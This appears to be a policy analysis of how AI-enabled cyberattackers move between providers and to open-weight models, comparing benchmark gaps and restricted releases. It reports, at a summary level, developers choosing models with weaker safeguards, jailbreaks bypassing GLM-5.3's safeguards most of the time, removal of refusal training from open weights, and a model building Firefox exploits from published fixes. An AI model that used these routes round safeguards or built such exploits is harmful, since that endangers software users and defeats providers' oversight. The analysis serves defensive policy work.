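In November 2008, the companies that connected McColo, a Californian web host, to the internet cut it off because criminals used its servers to control networks of hijacked computers. Spam measured by Google's email security service fell by about 70%, but returned to its old level by late March 2009, roughly four months later. This before-and-after count had no comparison group, but the drop was so sudden that the closure almost certainly caused it. Because McColo lost its connection altogether, the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had tightened its rules.

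A better study would count abuse at the provider that changed its rules and at similar providers that didn't, and would adjust for overall growth in abuse. Suppose monthly cases fall from 1,000 to 400 at the strict provider and rise from 4,000 to 4,450 at the others. If abuse was growing by 5% everywhere, the strict provider would otherwise have had 1,050 cases and the others 4,200. The strict provider therefore had 650 fewer cases than expected, of which 250, or 38%, moved to the others. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be 450 out of 600, or 75%. AI companies would have to pool their figures for such a study, and nobody seems to have published one on coding agents.

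The available evidence consists of individual cases. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the security skills of Claude Fable and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Like the Alibaba-linked operators who moved to a second pool of accounts, they were copying a model, so intruders may behave differently. The case suggests that a company that protects only its newest product can push abuse onto its older ones.

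Driving abusers to other tools can still hinder them, because they have to find new accounts, adapt their software and perhaps accept a weaker model. The black market is also unreliable. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their real Claude logins to sell to other resellers. Abusers who rely on such sellers risk being defrauded, but so do ordinary people looking for a discount.

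### Models without an account to close

An abuser can also download a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers can't ban users, monitor their work or withdraw the model once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, since people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

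The main drawback of open-weight models for the abuser is that they are less capable than the best closed models, which companies offer only through accounts. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared models' scores on a combined index of cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

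AISI's own estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so both models might do worse against a real company.

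Epoch AI's higher figure does not show that the gap has grown since July, because AISI measured from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it trailed by about four or five months. Epoch AI's six to seven months is still the relevant figure for an abuser choosing a tool in October. The gap on general tests may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put it at 93 days on December 3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public after Epoch AI's estimate.

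Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI calculated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

The largest models still don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Most people who want to run it privately would have to rent servers, so a cloud provider could still close their accounts. But if a coding service's checks push an intruder to a rented server, the intruder moves from a company that could see the attack to one that mostly sees network traffic. Even the cloud provider's check is lost once a smaller model that runs at home can do the same work. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the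 best models within a year.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit its own model

Developers can try to make a downloadable model less useful to attackers before they release it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

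| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, presumably because a model that is good at programming in general can work out much of the rest. An attacker could also choose the DeepSeek model, which did better on Moonshot's test. The effort is still useful, since restoring missing knowledge probably takes more work than undoing a trained refusal. It would achieve more if the other developers of leading open models did the same.

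### What a delay of months is worth

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos is the best example of what defenders can do with a delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which the study rates as similarly strong at building complete attacks, arrived within five months. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, but even a much smaller number of flaws would have been worth finding early.

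Finding a security flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers before it protects users, and this can happen more often when defenders find more flaws at once.

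The value of a delay also depends on who has to install the fixes. A browser can update itself within days, so five months is plenty. A hospital that updates its systems every three months also benefits. If it owns a scanner whose manufacturer no longer provides updates, the delay gives it time to disconnect the scanner, but only if somebody there knows about the problem. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because it reflects a large effort to repair software. But it also suggests that there are too few people to repair the flaws.

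Customer checks may slightly delay the next open model if they catch accounts like Zhipu's sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu used one American company's leading model to collect solutions to security exercises, and used Claude Opus 4.6, from another company, mainly to grade the results.

A delay does nothing against attacks that older models can already carry out. None of the break-ins in Anthropic's September report depended on a completely new technique; the attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. They also used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. A downloadable model could probably do much of that work today. A ban may still inconvenience these attackers, because a stolen key costs them almost nothing and hides them behind its owner, while running their own model takes hardware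 that somebody has to pay for.
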